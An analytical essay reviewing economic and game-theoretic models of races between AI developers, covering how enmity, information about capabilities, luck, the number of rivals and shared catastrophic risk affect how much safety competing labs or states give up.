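The people deploying models may not be the most optimistic. Amodei's estimate of the danger is among the highest from any company head, yet Anthropic has kept releasing models. He called for slower development on 12 September 2026, and CNA's *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* (2026) reports that two of his main competitors quickly endorsed his assessment. These men may fear a rival's system more than their own, in which case a high estimate of the danger could be a reason to continue. They may also think the danger will come from later systems. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Axios cites, found that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control, so a developer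 could release today's models and still expect a 25% chance of catastrophe from their successors.

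## The 2013 race model, in which the most capable team wins

If every project keeps to a fixed level of caution, a careless one can beat a more capable rival. But developers watch each other, and one that expects to lose can cut its precautions in response. Armstrong and colleagues built their model to find where these cuts stop. At that point, the most capable team wins and is never less careful than its closest rival, though every team may be running a high risk of disaster.

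As in the earlier examples, a team's score is its capability minus its caution, and the team with the highest score wins. There are *n* teams, *s* is a team's caution, and *μ* is the maximum capability (previously *m*). Each team again values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0. The enmity, *e*, is the same for every team and lies between 0 and 1.

Teams wouldn't need to calculate the paper's equilibrium to reach it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that each team might cut its precautions a little, see the others do the same, and cut again until further cuts no longer helped it. The level of precaution at which they stop depends on what the teams know about each other.

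### Nobody knows any capability

Suppose teams know nothing about capability, not even their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the position of AI researchers in 2013, who knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

All the teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its caution by a tiny amount, *ε*, it turns its narrowest defeats into victories. The chance that it would have lost by less than *ε* is *ε*/*μ*. Winning safely instead of letting an equally careful rival win is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), or *se*, so the cut gains the team *εse*/*μ*. It also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster, but only if the team wins, so the expected cost is *ε*/*n*. Gain and cost balance when

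*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

Caution can't exceed 1, which means total safety, so any larger result is treated as 1. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and *μ* = 1, each team chooses a caution of 0.5. If *μ* is 2 instead, each team chooses total safety and the risk is zero.

### Each team knows only its own

A team that knows its own capability, *x*, can adjust its caution to it. Take two teams, and suppose that each adds *a* units of caution for every unit of capability, so that *s* = *ax*. Its score then rises by only 1 − *a* per unit of capability. A team that cuts its caution by *ε* therefore overtakes every rival up to *ε*/(1 − *a*) stronger than itself, and its chance of winning rises by *ε*/((1 − *a*)*μ*). Each extra victory is worth *se* = *axe*. The cost is *ε* times the team's chance of winning, *x*/*μ*. The two sides balance when *a* = 1/(1 + *e*). The same reasoning for *n* teams gives

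*s*(*x*) = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1)

With two teams and an enmity of 1, each team gives up half its capability for caution. Stronger teams are more careful because they will probably win anyway, so they have more to lose from extra risk. A weak team has little to lose from building an unsafe system because it will probably never launch that system.

### Everyone knows everything

With public information, only the top two teams matter. Call the leader's advantage in capability Δ. To overtake a leader with caution *s*, the runner-up must cut its own caution to just below *s* − Δ. Its victory would then be worth about *s* − Δ, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking isn't worth it as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*, so the leader can safely raise its caution that far, and chooses

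*s* = Δ/*e*

Suppose the enmity is 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.2. The leader chooses a caution of 0.4. The runner-up would have to drop to 0.2 to draw level, which would give it a 20% chance of a safe victory worth 1. If it stays behind, there is a 40% chance that the leader wins safely, which is worth 0.5 to the runner-up. Both options have an expected value of 0.2, so the runner-up gains nothing by overtaking. At this break-even point, the runner-up's caution is always 1 − *e* times the leader's, or half in this case. With an enmity of 1, the runner-up would have to abandon every precaution to draw level.

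### Who wins, and how careful they are

In all three cases the most capable team comes first. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all are equally careful, so capability alone decides the order. When each team knows only its own capability, more capable teams are more careful, but caution rises more slowly than capability, so they still have higher scores. Armstrong and colleagues point out that the reverse would make no sense, because a team would give up some of its capability if having more lowered its chance of winning. When all capabilities are public, the leader can match the runner-up's score and still be more careful by Δ, so it never has a reason to give up first place.

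The winner can be much more cautious than the loser. Suppose two teams have private information, an enmity of 1 and *μ* = 2. The stronger team averages 1.33 in capability and 0.67 in caution, while the weaker team averages 0.67 in capability and 0.33 in caution. The risk of disaster is 33%, but it would be 67% if the weaker team always won. In this example the more cautious team wins, which is the opposite of the selection effect.

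The race is still dangerous because both teams cut corners, though this doesn't change which team wins, as with the haulage firms that both shorten their drivers' breaks. If both teams had chosen total safety, the same team would have won without any risk. The model therefore supports the idea of a race to the bottom, but not the claim that carelessness wins.

Several later papers describe the 2013 model correctly. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) cites it for the idea of "a race to the bottom on safety", and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites it for the point that the value of arriving first can weaken incentives for safety. Rendall and colleagues cite it when they warn that competition could loosen restraints.

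The result depends partly on the assumption that every team has the same enmity. With private information, a team that hated losing more than its rival would be less cautious at the same capability. It could then beat a slightly more capable team that minded losing less, so the race would again favor carelessness to some degree. This would not happen with public information, because the leader could match any score the runner-up reached while being more careful.

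### How much information adds to the danger

For two teams, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Enmity | *μ* | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | All public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

The first column of risks is simply 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if that is negative. The other two average over every capability the teams might have. With private information,

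risk = 1 − *nμ*/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1))

as long as *μ* is no more than *en* − *e* + 1. Above that, some teams are strong enough to choose total safety, and the risk becomes (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ/((*n* + 1)*μ*ⁿ). With public information,

risk = 1 − *μ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + (*μ* − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)*μ*ⁿ)

if *μ* is at least *e*. If it is smaller, the last term drops out, because no lead is then large enough for total safety.

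Armstrong and colleagues call this "the curse of too much information". Their abstract oversimplifies by stating that the danger grows the more teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. Ignorance is always safest in their model, but in the third row of the table, public information reduces the risk from 56% to 42%. The body of the paper acknowledges this exception, which arises when both enmity and *μ* are low.

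The exception arises because, with private information and an enmity of 0.5, teams each give up two-thirds of their capability for caution. This brings their scores close together, so a team can overtake many possible rivals with even a small cut in caution, and the temptation to cut stays strong although the teams are not very hostile. With public information, the leader knows exactly how far ahead it is, and halving the enmity doubles how cautious it can be, up to total safety.

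When *μ* is large, private information is safer than public information. Only weak teams take risks when information is private, and a weak team wins only if all its rivals are weak too, which becomes very unlikely as *μ* grows. When information is public, two strong teams will still take risks if they are close in capability.

More competitors make the race more dangerous when information is public or when teams have no information. With an enmity of 1 and *μ* = 2, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 42% to 67% with public information, and from zero to 60% with no information. With private information, adding teams can raise or lower the risk. At an enmity of 0.5 and *μ* = 6, the risk is 2.1% with two teams but 0.5% with five, because the most capable of five teams is unlikely to be weak.

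Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. They also suggest steering research towards kinds of AI where taking risks brings little advantage. They recommend that teams share more information when capability matters little and enmity is low, and otherwise keep it private, though they note that secrecy makes trust harder to build. In the abstract of the 2016 journal version, they made their recommendations conditional on the results holding in more realistic models, and the result about information has not fully held.

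### What changes when luck matters

In the 2013 model, the team with the higher score always wins, even if it is ahead by a hair. Research is rarely so predictable. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep the capabilities, caution and payoffs but let luck affect the result. They consider two states, and a state whose score is higher by *g* wins with probability

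1/(1 + exp(−*Dg*))

where *D* is the decisiveness of the race. At *D* = 0, each state wins half the time whatever it does. A score lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning at *D* = 1, 65% at *D* = 6 and 88% at *D* = 20. As *D* grows without limit, the leader becomes certain to win and the 2013 model returns.

Luck makes the biggest difference when two states know that they are equally capable. In the 2013 model this is the worst possible situation, because neither has a lead that would let it be cautious and still win. Both drop every precaution, and disaster is certain. When luck also affects who wins, a small cut in caution only slightly improves a state's chance of winning, and the equilibrium caution for two equal states is 2/(*eD*), again with a maximum of 1. If the enmity is 0.9, both choose total safety at *D* = 2, about 0.37 at *D* = 6 and 0.11 at *D* = 20.

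Under private information, the danger falls more slowly as luck plays a larger role in the race. Most of the danger comes from states that know they are weak but not how strong their rival is. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that a moderate amount of luck barely changes these states' chances of winning, so they have little reason to become more careful.

They compare the cases with an enmity of 0.9 and *μ* = 1.44. At these values the 2013 formulas give almost exactly the same risk, about 49%, whether information is private or public, so any gap between the two comes from luck. Private information is more dangerous when *D* is below 6, and public information is more dangerous when *D* is above 6. Other values of enmity and *μ* would move the crossing point, but the pattern is general enough for them to conclude that public information is safer except in highly decisive races. Knowing nothing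 is still at least as safe as knowing only one's own capability.

The correction to the 2013 result therefore concerns information, and the more careful side still usually wins. With an enmity of 0.9, *D* = 6 and public information, a state that leads by 0.43 in capability chooses a caution of about 0.59, and its rival about 0.30. The leader wins 70% of the time, and the rival wins the other 30% by luck, because its lower caution doesn't make up for its lower capability.

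### Missiles, satellites and bombs

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their findings with Cold War races. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and America built them quickly. By 1961, when the Americans discovered their mistake, they had 40 and the Soviets had 4. On this account, America wrongly thought it was behind and took risks that accurate public information might have prevented.

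The space race is their example of public information making a close contest worse. The United States gave its satellite programme little urgency until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. It then hurried, failed a test in December, and reached orbit in January 1958. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret between 1979 and 1990 without provoking its rivals into a race.

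These cases fit the model but do little to test it. The paper gives only one for each combination of information and capability gap it considers, plus a fourth example about states that stay within the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The missile case also involves a deliberate bluff, which is worse than a lack of information. In all of them, the evidence is mostly about how fast states built things, while the model is about how much safety they gave up for speed.

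The atomic bomb bears more directly on safety. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much extra effort would help. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for the Americans to forecast when they would have a weapon. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this as a rise in decisiveness and connect it to the decision to go ahead with the first test. The physicist Edward Teller had feared that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere, and although calculations had shown this to be improbable, he and his colleagues remained worried until the test was over. By 1942, however, the United States was also at war with Germany. Higher enmity would have had the same effect in the model, so the case is not evidence for one explanation over the other.

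### Whether AI developers should reveal their capabilities

In an Effective Altruism Forum summary of their paper, Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that leading AI labs regularly published their results and still invested in safety. In the 2013 model, labs that know they are close in capability cut almost all their precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to luck, since labs that cannot be sure what will work gain little from taking risks. They may be right, but low enmity between labs or cheap safety work would explain it equally well.

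Emery-Xu and colleagues' advice on disclosure changes as a technology matures. They expect decisiveness to be low in new fields and high when a system is an iteration of an existing one, or when the race is nearly over. Publishing capabilities would then help early on and do harm near the end. But developers would most want to know where they stand near the end, and a government that had spent years encouraging openness might struggle to reverse it. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own.

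AI developers today have something between private and public information. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that can see a rival's internal systems only after a delay, when the rival deploys them. Secrecy also has a drawback that a model with a single round of choices can't capture. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* reports that Fudenberg and Koh (2026), who study two firms choosing how fast to advance over time, found that hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to sustain a slower pace. A firm is unlikely to keep to an agreement if it can't see whether its rival is doing the same.

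### When the loser can cause a disaster too

The 2013 model also assumes that only the winner's caution matters. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this by making overall safety a weighted average of both states' caution. The more the loser's caution counts, the more dangerous the race becomes, because each state gets less of the benefit of its own caution. In a race between two states that know nothing about capability, with an enmity of 1, *μ* = 2 and no luck, both choose total safety if only the winner's caution counts. If both states' caution counts equally, half the benefit of each state's precautions goes to making its rival's victory safe, which is worth nothing to that state. Both therefore cut their caution to 0.5, and the risk rises from zero to 50%.

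They also let states differ in how much each minds a disaster, and assume that democracies mind it more than autocracies do, which is debatable. In the model, a democracy chooses less caution against an autocracy than it would against another democracy, which is another case of the race to the bottom.

### A model in which the leader pauses

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a recent descendant of the 2013 model, does contain a contest between a careful leader and a careless rival. Two states each choose between pausing, which carries no risk, and racing, which carries a 15% risk of disaster if the racing state wins. The paper presents it as an advance that a disaster can be worse than a safe victory is good, but the 2013 model already allows this through low enmity. If a safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat 0 and a disaster −2, then defeat is 1 point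 worse than a safe victory and disaster is 3 points worse, which is an enmity of one-third. The larger changes from the 2013 model are the role of luck and the all-or-nothing choice between pausing and racing.

Roussel and colleagues find conditions under which the leader pauses while the trailing state races, which they call "subversion". With the payoffs above, a decisiveness of 10 and a capability gap of 0.2, the leader would win 88% of the time if both states paused. In equilibrium, the leader pauses because it is likely to win and has more to fear from a disaster. The trailing state races, raising its chance of winning from 12% to 38%.

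Carelessness helps the trailing state here, but the careful leader is still the favourite. At this level of decisiveness, the formulas make the racing state more likely to win than the leader in a subversion equilibrium only if the capability gap is between about 0.13 and 0.15. If the gap is smaller, the leader no longer always pauses when its rival would race. The trailing state can't close a larger gap because it gains only 0.15 by racing.

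## Why rivals settle at the level of the most reckless one

In the 2013 model, the danger depends only on the winner's caution. Polborn analyses a race in which the danger depends only on the least cautious project, whether or not it wins. His main result is that all the other projects lower their caution to match. The most reckless project then wins no more often than any other, but its preferences determine how much danger everyone faces.

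Each project chooses *x*, the amount of freedom its AI has to act on its own. More freedom means less caution and a more powerful system. If any project's *x* exceeds a critical level, AI causes a shared disaster. Nobody knows what that level is, but it is the same for every project, so safety depends only on the highest *x*.

If there is no disaster, the projects compete for a prize, and each one's chance of winning is

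*x*ᵅ / (the sum of *x*ᵅ over all projects)

Here *α* is the decisiveness of the contest. At *α* = 2, a project with twice its rival's *x* is four times as likely to win as the rival.

A disaster is worth −1 to every project, losing safely is worth 0, and winning is worth *π*, which can differ between projects. The most reckless project is the one with the highest *π*. A project with a *π* of 0.5 would accept at most a one-in-three chance of disaster if it were sure to win otherwise, so its enmity is one-third. In general, enmity is *π*/(1 + *π*).

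When Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, heard that a bomb might make the ocean explode, he thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to take the chance, which corresponds to a *π* of zero. He later set a limit of about three in a million, and work continued when the calculated risk was slightly lower. Polborn calls that precision "pure fantasy", because the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had the right model. An early hydrogen bomb later exploded with two and a half times the force its designers had calculated.

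### Why no project stays more careful than the rest

Suppose the chance of disaster equals the highest *x*, so an *x* of 0.4 means a 40% risk. One of two projects chooses 0.4 and the other chooses 0.2. With *α* = 2, the careful project wins only 20% of the time when there is no disaster. If it moves up to 0.4, that share rises to 50%, and the risk stays at 40% because its rival had already chosen 0.4.

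Any project more careful than the riskiest one can gain in the same way without reducing safety. So in every pure-strategy equilibrium, where each project picks a single level of caution instead of choosing at random, all projects pick the same level.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer studied a related problem in 1983 and reached a more hopeful conclusion. In his example, each landowner on an island builds one stretch of the sea wall. The water comes in at the lowest stretch, so an owner who skimps floods their own land along with everyone else's. Hirshleifer found that people provide considerably more of this kind of protection than of ordinary shared goods. An AI developer that skimps on safety also endangers itself along with everyone else, but it improves its chance of winning the race.

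The prediction that rivals settle at the same safety level depends on two simplifying assumptions. The first is that all projects are equally capable, so the model leaves out reckless projects that are too far behind the frontier to matter. The second is that loosening safety adds no expense. Polborn notes that if more powerful systems cost more to build, projects that care much less about winning may stop at a safer level than the rest.

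### How far they sink

Once all the projects are level, further loosening does add to the danger. A better chance of winning is worth most to the project with the highest *π*, so that project is the first to be tempted. If it is content with the present level, so is everyone else. For a level short of complete recklessness to be an equilibrium, it must satisfy

(*N* − 1)/*N*² × *π*/(1 + *π*/*N*) × *α* ≤ survival elasticity

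where *N* is the number of projects and *π* belongs to the most reckless one. The survival elasticity is the percentage by which the chance of avoiding disaster falls when *x* rises by 1%. If that chance falls from 60% to 58.8%, which is a fiftieth of its value, the elasticity is 2.

The left side measures how tempted a project is to loosen its safety precautions. Multiplying (*N* − 1)/*N*² by *α* gives the increase in its chance of winning from loosening them by 1%, which is half a percentage point for two projects at *α* = 2. That increase is worth more when the prize, *π*, is larger. The term 1 + *π*/*N* is what the project would lose in a disaster, including its share of the prize.

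With *π* = 0.5 and *α* = 2, the left side is 0.20 for two projects. When the risk equals *x*, the elasticity is the risk divided by the chance of survival, so the lowest risk at which the two could settle is 0.20/1.20, or 16.7%. If both had a *π* of only 0.1, they could settle at 4.5%. One reckless project therefore raises the risk from 4.5% to 16.7%. The other project matches it without changing its own values, and each still wins half the time.

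Projects that care little about winning can still face great danger if the contest is decisive enough. With two projects, a *π* of 0.1 and an *α* of 30, the lowest risk is 42%. Making the technology safer doesn't help in this example either. If research halved the risk at every level of freedom, the projects would double the freedom and return to the same risk, unless they had no more freedom to give.

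These are the best outcomes available. The projects could also get stuck at any higher level of recklessness, up to the maximum, since one that became more cautious alone would hurt its chances without making anybody safer. Polborn follows Hirshleifer in treating the best equilibrium as the natural one to settle on, which seems optimistic for rivals who may not trust each other. The condition is also only a minimum test, because it rules out a gain from being slightly less cautious but not from being much less cautious, although in the examples here a project wouldn't gain from that either.

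### Why two rivals can be worse than five

With five projects instead of two, the left side of the condition falls from 0.20 to about 0.145, and the lowest risk falls from 16.7% to 12.7%. A 1% loosening now raises a project's chance of winning by only 0.32 percentage points instead of 0.5, because a slight advantage is less likely to beat four rivals than one. The project's loss in a disaster hardly shrinks, from 1.25 to 1.10. As Polborn puts it, "dead is dead", however many others die too. A single developer would take no risk at all because it has nobody to beat, so the danger appears when a second project enters and declines as more join.

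This result holds only if *π* is at most 1. Polborn considers that a mild assumption, because a project with a higher *π* would rather take an even bet between victory and catastrophe than lose safely. But a *π* of 1 corresponds to an enmity of only 0.5, and the American Treasury Secretary's remark that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead implies a much higher enmity. At an enmity of 0.95, *π* is 19, and the danger keeps rising as rivals are added, until there are five.

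### Why a later model gives the opposite answer

A year later Polborn wrote *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* with Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Wioletta Dziuda. In that paper, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, each puts a larger share of what it has into speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

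In the 2025 model, caution uses no resources, and each additional rival has a system as strong as everyone else's. The model therefore describes labs deciding how tightly to restrict systems they already have. In the 2026 model, each additional rival divides the existing pool of resources further, and any unit a lab uses for safety can't be used for the race. This model therefore describes labs deciding how to use their chips and staff.

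Besides scarcity, the assumption about how the labs' separate risks combine also matters. It is crucial in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, where the danger rises with the number of labs even though each lab keeps its own computing power however many others there are. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) compare a race in which every developer can independently cause a disaster with one in which only the winner can. Their advice on which developer a government should subsidise sometimes differs between the two cases.

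Take two projects whose systems carry risks of 10% and 50%, and suppose that the careful one stops being careful:

| Whose system can cause the disaster | Risk if the careful project stays at 10% | Risk if it goes to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Only the winner's | 10% or 50%, depending on who wins | 50% |
| Any, with one critical level for all | 50% | 50% |
| Any, independently | 55% | 75% |

The careful project gives up its restraint when there is one critical level, because restraint then makes no difference. If the risks are independent, its restraint still protects everyone, including itself, so it has a reason to stay more careful than its rival.

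Independent risks also change what happens when all the labs are level. With one critical level, the first of five labs to loosen raises the danger for the whole industry by the full amount. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, each lab contributes only a fifth of the industry's hazard, so it counts only a fifth of the harm it would do if all five sped up together. With more labs, each counts less. These are the risks in the two models:

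| Number of rivals | One critical level, *π* = 0.5, *α* = 2 | One critical level, *π* = 3, *α* = 2 | Each lab adds its own hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17% | 38% | 53% |
| 3 | 16% | 40% | 75% |
| 5 | 13% | 38% | 81% |

The last column is useful mainly for its direction, because its 75% is an assumption taken from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. In that model, keeping three labs but making the contest half as decisive lowers the risk to 49%, a slightly larger reduction than removing one lab achieves.

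The last column assumes that the industry's total hazard stays the same as labs join, provided each devotes the same share of its computing power to research. If each new lab instead adds a fixed hazard, the incentive from the prize is strongest with three labs and then weakens. Polborn's condition with *π* = 3 also peaks at three labs, because the term for the prize has the same form in both models. With more than three labs, each may therefore race less hard. The total risk still rises, at least up to five labs, because more systems could fail.

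Leading developers use similar methods, so a flaw in one model may well exist in the others, which supports assuming a single critical level for all of them. But a stolen model or a botched test happens at one lab at a time. The break-ins that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the summer of 2026 had a similar cause but were separate events, and another lab would have added another chance of a break-in. So I think extra frontier labs are more likely to increase the danger than reduce it, though by less than if each lab's risks were fully independent.

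### When a rival's launch is a free test

Firms whose systems carry similar risks can also learn from each other. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, consider two firms that can each launch a system now or test it privately and decide later. A launch shows whether the system is safe, and the firm can withdraw it if it isn't. The firm that launches first gains a lasting advantage in market share.

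Competition can make both firms launch earlier than would maximise their joint profits. This becomes more likely as their technologies become more alike, because similar systems tend to be safe together. A head start is valuable only if the rival's system also turns out to be safe, since otherwise there is no rival to keep out. Sometimes each firm launches early only because it expects the other to.

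Competition can also make firms delay a launch. When private tests are unreliable, each firm may wait in the hope that its rival will launch first and reveal the danger. For a given first-mover advantage, Choi and colleagues find that firms launch too early at fairly low levels of risk, too rarely at higher levels, and not at all when the risk is high enough. This is some reassurance about faults that a company can discover and fix, but not about an irreversible disaster, which would also harm the rival that waited.

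### Why a firm races when it expects to lose by it

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* identifies a critical number of firms, above which they race even though each expects to lose if somebody achieves AGI. With fewer firms, each expects to gain.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that AGI carries a 10% risk of disaster, and that disaster is again worth −1, winning 0.5 and losing safely 0. Each of four equal firms expects 0.9 × ¼ × 0.5 − 0.1, or just over +0.01. With five firms, each has a smaller chance of winning and expects −0.01. All five would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a firm that dropped out while the others continued would expect −0.1, since it would face the same risk with no chance of the prize. In the 2026 model, the risk also rises with the number of firms, which lowers the critical size.

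Dziuda told UChicago News that firms race "because other firms are racing". A catastrophe would affect them whether they took part or not, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

Extra resources always bring AGI closer. In a market with few firms, they can also make it safer, because firms spend some of the resources on safety, but beyond the critical size they make it more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous in a small market and safer in a crowded one. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

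The researchers think this helps explain why company heads warn about AI while spending billions on it. Bueno de Mesquita adds that firms may support regulation because rules that bind everyone relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. Both explanations are plausible, but the behaviour doesn't show that the industry has passed the critical size. A chief executive who sees a 25% chance of catastrophe may value success so highly that racing still seems worthwhile, and would then want to build AGI even without rivals.

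### Whether one firm's caution spreads

According to UChicago News, the 2026 model also implies that if a firm convincingly commits to caution, its rivals should slow down too, and everyone may end up better off. In the 2025 model, a single firm's restraint achieves nothing once the others have settled at a riskier level.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* quantifies the claim for three labs that each start with half their computing power in research that makes AI more capable. If one lab cuts its share to 0.06%, the level that would be best for all three together, its two rivals cut theirs to 35%, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. If all three cut to 0.06%, the risk would be 6%. Even with its rivals' partial response, one lab's restraint therefore reduces the risk by only about a quarter as much as a common rule would.

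When one lab holds back, each rival has a better chance of winning the prize, so it has more to lose in a disaster and a reason to slow down. But each rival also has fewer serious competitors, and a small lead counts for more against one competitor than against two, which is a reason to speed up. If the lab holds back only slightly, the reason to slow down is stronger only if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what a surviving lab is worth without the prize, where *N* is the number of labs. This is always true with two labs. With three, the prize must be worth more than three times as much, and with five, more than 15 times. A small step by one lab is therefore most likely to make the others more careful when there are few labs.

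A voluntary promise by all the labs to slow down has a different weakness, which is that once they had slowed, each would gain by speeding up again. After the heads of the leading labs called for slower development in September 2026, Martin observed in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that none of their companies wanted to slow down alone without some assurance that the others would not take advantage.

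## When a danger shared by all makes rivals hold back

In the 2013 model and in Polborn's, developers make one choice and then wait for the result. Real developers can pause, see whether a rival pauses too, and resume if it doesn't. Economists who model races that unfold over time disagree about whether fear of a shared disaster can restrain competitors.

### How the size of the disaster drops out

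David Tan reaches the bleakest answer in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Two states are close to deploying AGI. The state that deploys first pays a cost and, if its system is safe, takes the whole prize. If the system is unsafe, both states suffer the same loss. Suppose the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10, a disaster costs each state 1,000, and either state's system has an 80% chance of being safe. One state's choice is then:

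- deploy first: 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 − 10 = −130
- let the rival deploy first: −0.2 × 1,000 = −200

Both results are terrible, but deploying first is better by 70. If the disaster were ten times worse, the results would be −1,930 and −2,000, still a difference of 70. The expected loss from disaster is the same in both cases, so it cancels out.

In this example, a state prefers to go first if the prize is worth more than 12.5, but it expects to gain from deploying only if the prize is worth more than 262.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". A worse disaster widens this region by raising the upper value without changing the lower one.

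Nuclear deterrence works differently in Tan's account because a state that doesn't strike first can expect peace if its enemy also holds back. The harm from a nuclear war therefore counts only against striking. With the same numbers, a first strike would be worthwhile only for a prize above 262.5.

The cancellation assumes that the rival is about to deploy anyway, that its system is exactly as risky, and that a disaster would harm both states equally. The first assumption matters most. If the rival would also wait, the alternative to −130 is zero rather than −200. Tan does assume that systems become safer with more research, but he compares going first with going second at a single moment, which leaves out the safety both states would gain by waiting.

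Tan defends this by saying that he is describing a race already under way, in which a rival accelerates by default. He contrasts his model with *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon. By his summary, they find that mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan thinks this describes the choice states face before a race begins.

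Tan's remedies change the payoffs instead of relying on fear. In his example, giving the loser 49% of the prize would keep the states from deploying earlier than their joint interest requires. So would making the deploying state liable for 2,000, which is twice each state's loss from the disaster and 20 times the prize. Tan accepts that nobody could post collateral for a global catastrophe.

### Stopping where a rival can see it

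At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed that this would be better, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask when two firms would stop without an agreement.

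In the model, both firms advance at the same speed until each chooses to stop for good. The hazard, or the rate at which disaster strikes, depends on the more advanced firm's technology and falls to zero once both have stopped. A disaster ends both firms' profits. Once one firm has stopped, the other stops when the hazard exceeds the rate at which further progress would raise its profits.

This lets each firm end the race if the hazard is high enough, because its rival sees it stop and stops too. In Polborn's game, where everyone chooses at once, a firm that becomes more careful alone achieves nothing. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when firms see each other's decisions immediately, no equilibrium goes beyond the point where the hazard equals the gain from continuing against a rival at the same level. The argument extends to more than two firms.

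The point at which rivals hold back may still be very dangerous. In one example, with rates taken as annual, better technology raises a firm's profits by 30% a year even if its market share stays the same, and taking share from an equal rival adds another 50 percentage points. The firms would stop when the hazard reached 30% a year if they weren't competing for market share, but with that competition they can carry on until it reaches 80%.

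A firm that stops loses ground until its rival notices, and the danger continues in the meantime. If the rival takes long enough to notice, racing until disaster strikes becomes an equilibrium. In another of the paper's examples, the average delay would have to exceed 15 years for this to happen, but the hazard in that example is so high that disaster would strike after about a year on average. With a milder danger, a shorter delay would be enough.

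Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a rival might be a "crazy" type that never stops. If each firm thinks this likely enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even when both firms are willing to stop. With the same extreme hazard and instant news, a firm would stop first if it saw about a 5% chance that its rival would follow.

Faster news can also do harm. Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. If news that a rival has stopped takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive on average, the firms can still coordinate on stopping, because waiting for proof would be too dangerous. If it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops. If it takes less than seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile. Partial monitoring may therefore be worse than hardly any, though only at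 certain levels of trust.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

After Amodei called for "pacing the frontier" in September 2026, the same economists published *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which models firms that can slow down and speed up again. Each of two firms chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or society's preparedness, advances at a fixed speed between 0 and 1. The leader's capability poses no danger while it is at or below the threshold. Above the threshold it creates a hazard, which can grow as the leader gets further past it. Firms that advance with the threshold are "pacing".

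The following annual rates are made up. At full speed, a firm's own progress adds 50 percentage points to its profit growth, and its rival's progress takes away 45. Profits therefore grow by 5% a year if both race. The safety threshold moves at half of full speed, so profits grow by 2.5% if both pace. Suppose the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. The result depends on how high it is:

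| Hazard per year | Equilibrium | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2.5% | Only racing | Racing adds 2.5 points of growth, which outweighs the risk |
| 2.5% to 25% | Racing or pacing | Both firms prefer pacing, but slowing alone costs 25 points of growth |
| Above 25% | Only pacing | A leader gains by slowing even if its rival never does |

In general, if a firm's own progress adds *a* to its profit growth, its rival's takes away *b*, and safety advances at speed *g*, the two limits are

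(1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*) and (1 − *g*)*a*

When the hazard grows with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold equally valuable. They compare two simple strategies in which firms respond only to their current positions. "Only pacing" therefore means that racing everywhere is no longer an equilibrium, not that firms pace from every starting point.

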